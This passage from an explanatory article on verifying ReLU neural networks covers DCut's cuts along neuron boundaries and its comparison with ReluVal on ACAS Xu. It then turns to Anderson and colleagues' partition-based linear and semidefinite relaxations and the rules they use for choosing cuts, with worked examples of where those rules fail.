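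The parts are no longer boxes, but fast linear bounds need a lower and an upper limit for each input. DCut therefore changes coordinates. It makes the neuron's linear function the direction of the first new axis and chooses the other axes to complete the set. A linear-programming solver then finds the lowest and highest value of each new coordinate, subject to the original box and every cut made so far. These limits form a box in the new coordinates. DCut adds the change of coordinates to the network as an extra first layer and computes the bounds as usual.

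The new box is usually larger than the part it encloses. In the max example, the half where y exceeds x is a triangle with area ½, and the new box around it has area 1, the same as the original square. The upper bound on the output stays at its root value of 1.5. DCut therefore computes a second set of bounds in the original coordinates, keeping what it has already proved about the neurons. It now treats ReLU(y − x) as on, so the output is exactly y, which is at most 1.

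For f = |x1 − x2|, the useful bound comes from the other pass, the one in the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, f = x1 − x2 on the half where the neuron is on, and the minimum of x1 − x2 over the whole square is −2, which is no improvement. In the new coordinates, x1 − x2 can't be negative on that half, so the lower bound is 0. A verifier that skipped either pass would fail on one of these two examples.

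With five inputs, each part needs up to ten linear programs to find its new limits, in addition to the two sets of bounds. The programs are small because they have only five variables and a few inequalities for each earlier cut, and, unlike the shadow-price verifier's programs, they don't include the network.

DCut's cuts resemble splits on neurons. Lemesle and colleagues note that such a split narrows several inputs at once, because a neuron usually depends on several. However, a cut along one neuron's bend guarantees stability only for that neuron.

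### Fewer regions, but usually more time

In Hjort and Rezine's comparison with ReluVal, DCut analysed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the ACAS Xu instances, including all 39 instances of property 3 and 86% of the 44 instances of property 1. On one instance of property 1, DCut needed 17,532 verified subproblems and ReluVal needed 621,592. On one instance of property 3, DCut needed 64 and ReluVal needed about 33,000.

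DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the instances. Most were easy for it anyway, with 91% taking less than ten seconds and averaging 0.69 seconds. The longest took 146 seconds on a 16-core processor.

The paper's conclusion also claims that DCut's subproblems are shallower on average, but in its results this held for only 46% of the instances overall and 23% of those for property 1. Hjort and Rezine suggest that DCut settles the easy regions early and then has to cut the remaining ones many times, or that its way of choosing neurons isn't good enough.

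The comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from the direction of the cuts. DCut is built on ReluVal, but it also uses Neurify's tighter sloping lines and keeps neuron ranges from earlier bounds, and either change would shrink the search even with ordinary cuts. The paper doesn't include the test that would settle this, a version of DCut that bisects coordinates and keeps the other improvements. Hjort and Rezine suspect that their method is most useful when the property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, as in the two examples above.

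### Which cut is provably best?

In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) aim to choose a cut using a proved limit on how loose the relaxation is, instead of a plausible score. They analyse two relaxations, mainly for networks with one hidden layer, and reach a different kind of cut for each.

The first relaxation is a linear program like BaBSB's, with both lower lines for every unstable neuron. It computes the minimum of |x1 − x2| exactly, so it proves the diagonal example without any cut. With one hidden layer, only neurons with a negative weight in f can make the relaxation loose, because only they use the upper line.

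Cutting along the bends of all the hidden neurons removes the looseness completely, but it can create 2^n parts for n neurons. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask which single neuron's bend is the best place to cut. The score of a neuron with a negative weight is

score = |weight| × u·|l|/(u − l)

and neurons with a positive weight score zero. The fraction is the height of the upper line at the bend. The sum of the scores is an upper limit on the looseness, and cutting along the bend of the neuron with the highest score reduces this limit the most.

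For example, the function 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − ½) has a true minimum of 0 on the same square, but the linear program's bound is −1.5. The first neuron scores 0 and the second scores 1.875, so the cut runs along the second neuron's boundary, x1 − x2 = ½. The bound is then exact on both sides. The linear program needs no change of coordinates because the cut only adds an inequality.

To derive the limit, Anderson and colleagues assume that the worst input for the relaxation is close to the worst input for the network. With one hidden layer, the limit holds without that assumption. The network's output at the relaxation's worst input can't be lower than the true minimum, so the looseness is at most the gap between the network's output and the relaxation's output at that input. Each neuron with a negative weight adds at most its score to the gap, and the others add nothing.

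Reducing the limit on the looseness doesn't always reduce the looseness. Let f = −4·ReLU(y) + 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), with x and y in [−1, 1]. The neuron for y scores 2 and the neuron for x − ½ scores 0.75, so the rule cuts at y = 0. But the upper line for ReLU(y) is already exact at y = 1, where the minimum lies, so the bound stays at −4.5 on the half where y ≥ 0. Cutting at x = ½ instead raises the bound to −4, the true minimum.

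Anderson and colleagues justify working with the limit by proving that finding the cuts that minimise the actual looseness is NP-hard. Their proof covers choosing a whole set of neurons from the first layer. To choose a single cut, a verifier can use lookahead over neurons, which solves two linear programs for each neuron and takes polynomial time.

In tests on a small classifier of iris flowers with one hidden layer, the linear program proved the property for all ten inputs with the best cut and for none without it. On random networks with five inputs and ten neurons per layer, one cut tightened the bound by 31% with one hidden layer, 3% with two, and 0.00% with three to six. The choice of neuron in the deeper networks was partly random, so this is a weak test of the rule, but it may matter for ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers.

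### A coordinate rule that can starve the others

The second relaxation is a semidefinite program over one matrix that contains the inputs, the neuron values and all their products. For an actual input, this matrix has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation drops this requirement, which makes the problem tractable but also allows matrices that no input produces.

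Here Anderson and colleagues cut along coordinates, and they prove that dividing a chosen coordinate into equal parts minimises an upper bound on how far the matrix is from rank 1. That bound is a quarter of the sum of the squared widths, so by itself it would favour cutting the widest coordinate. However, they choose the coordinate using an upper bound on the looseness. This second bound is proportional to the largest absolute value that any input can take, so it favours cutting the coordinate that can take that value, however narrow its range.

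The proof assumes one hidden layer, with each neuron's input weights rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. It also requires that the chosen coordinate's two limits differ in absolute value and that no other coordinate ties with it. Even then, the proof bounds the looseness on only one of the two halves.

Cutting the input with the largest absolute limit makes the choice depend on where each input's zero lies as well as on its units. An input between 100 and 101 ranks above one between −1 and 1. In the scaled box of ACAS Xu's property 1, the distance runs from 0.60 to 0.68 and each angle from −0.5 to 0.5, so the rule cuts the distance. In the half that contains 0.68, the distance still has the largest absolute limit, so the rule cuts it again and never cuts an angle on that path. A search that uses this rule at every step can therefore run forever, which can't happen with the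 longest-edge rule.

On the same random networks, one cut by this rule tightened the semidefinite bound by 1% with one hidden layer and by 5% to 20% with two to six layers. These bounds were far tighter than the linear program's, but computing each one took about a second in MATLAB on a laptop, so a search through 10,000 boxes would take nearly three hours.
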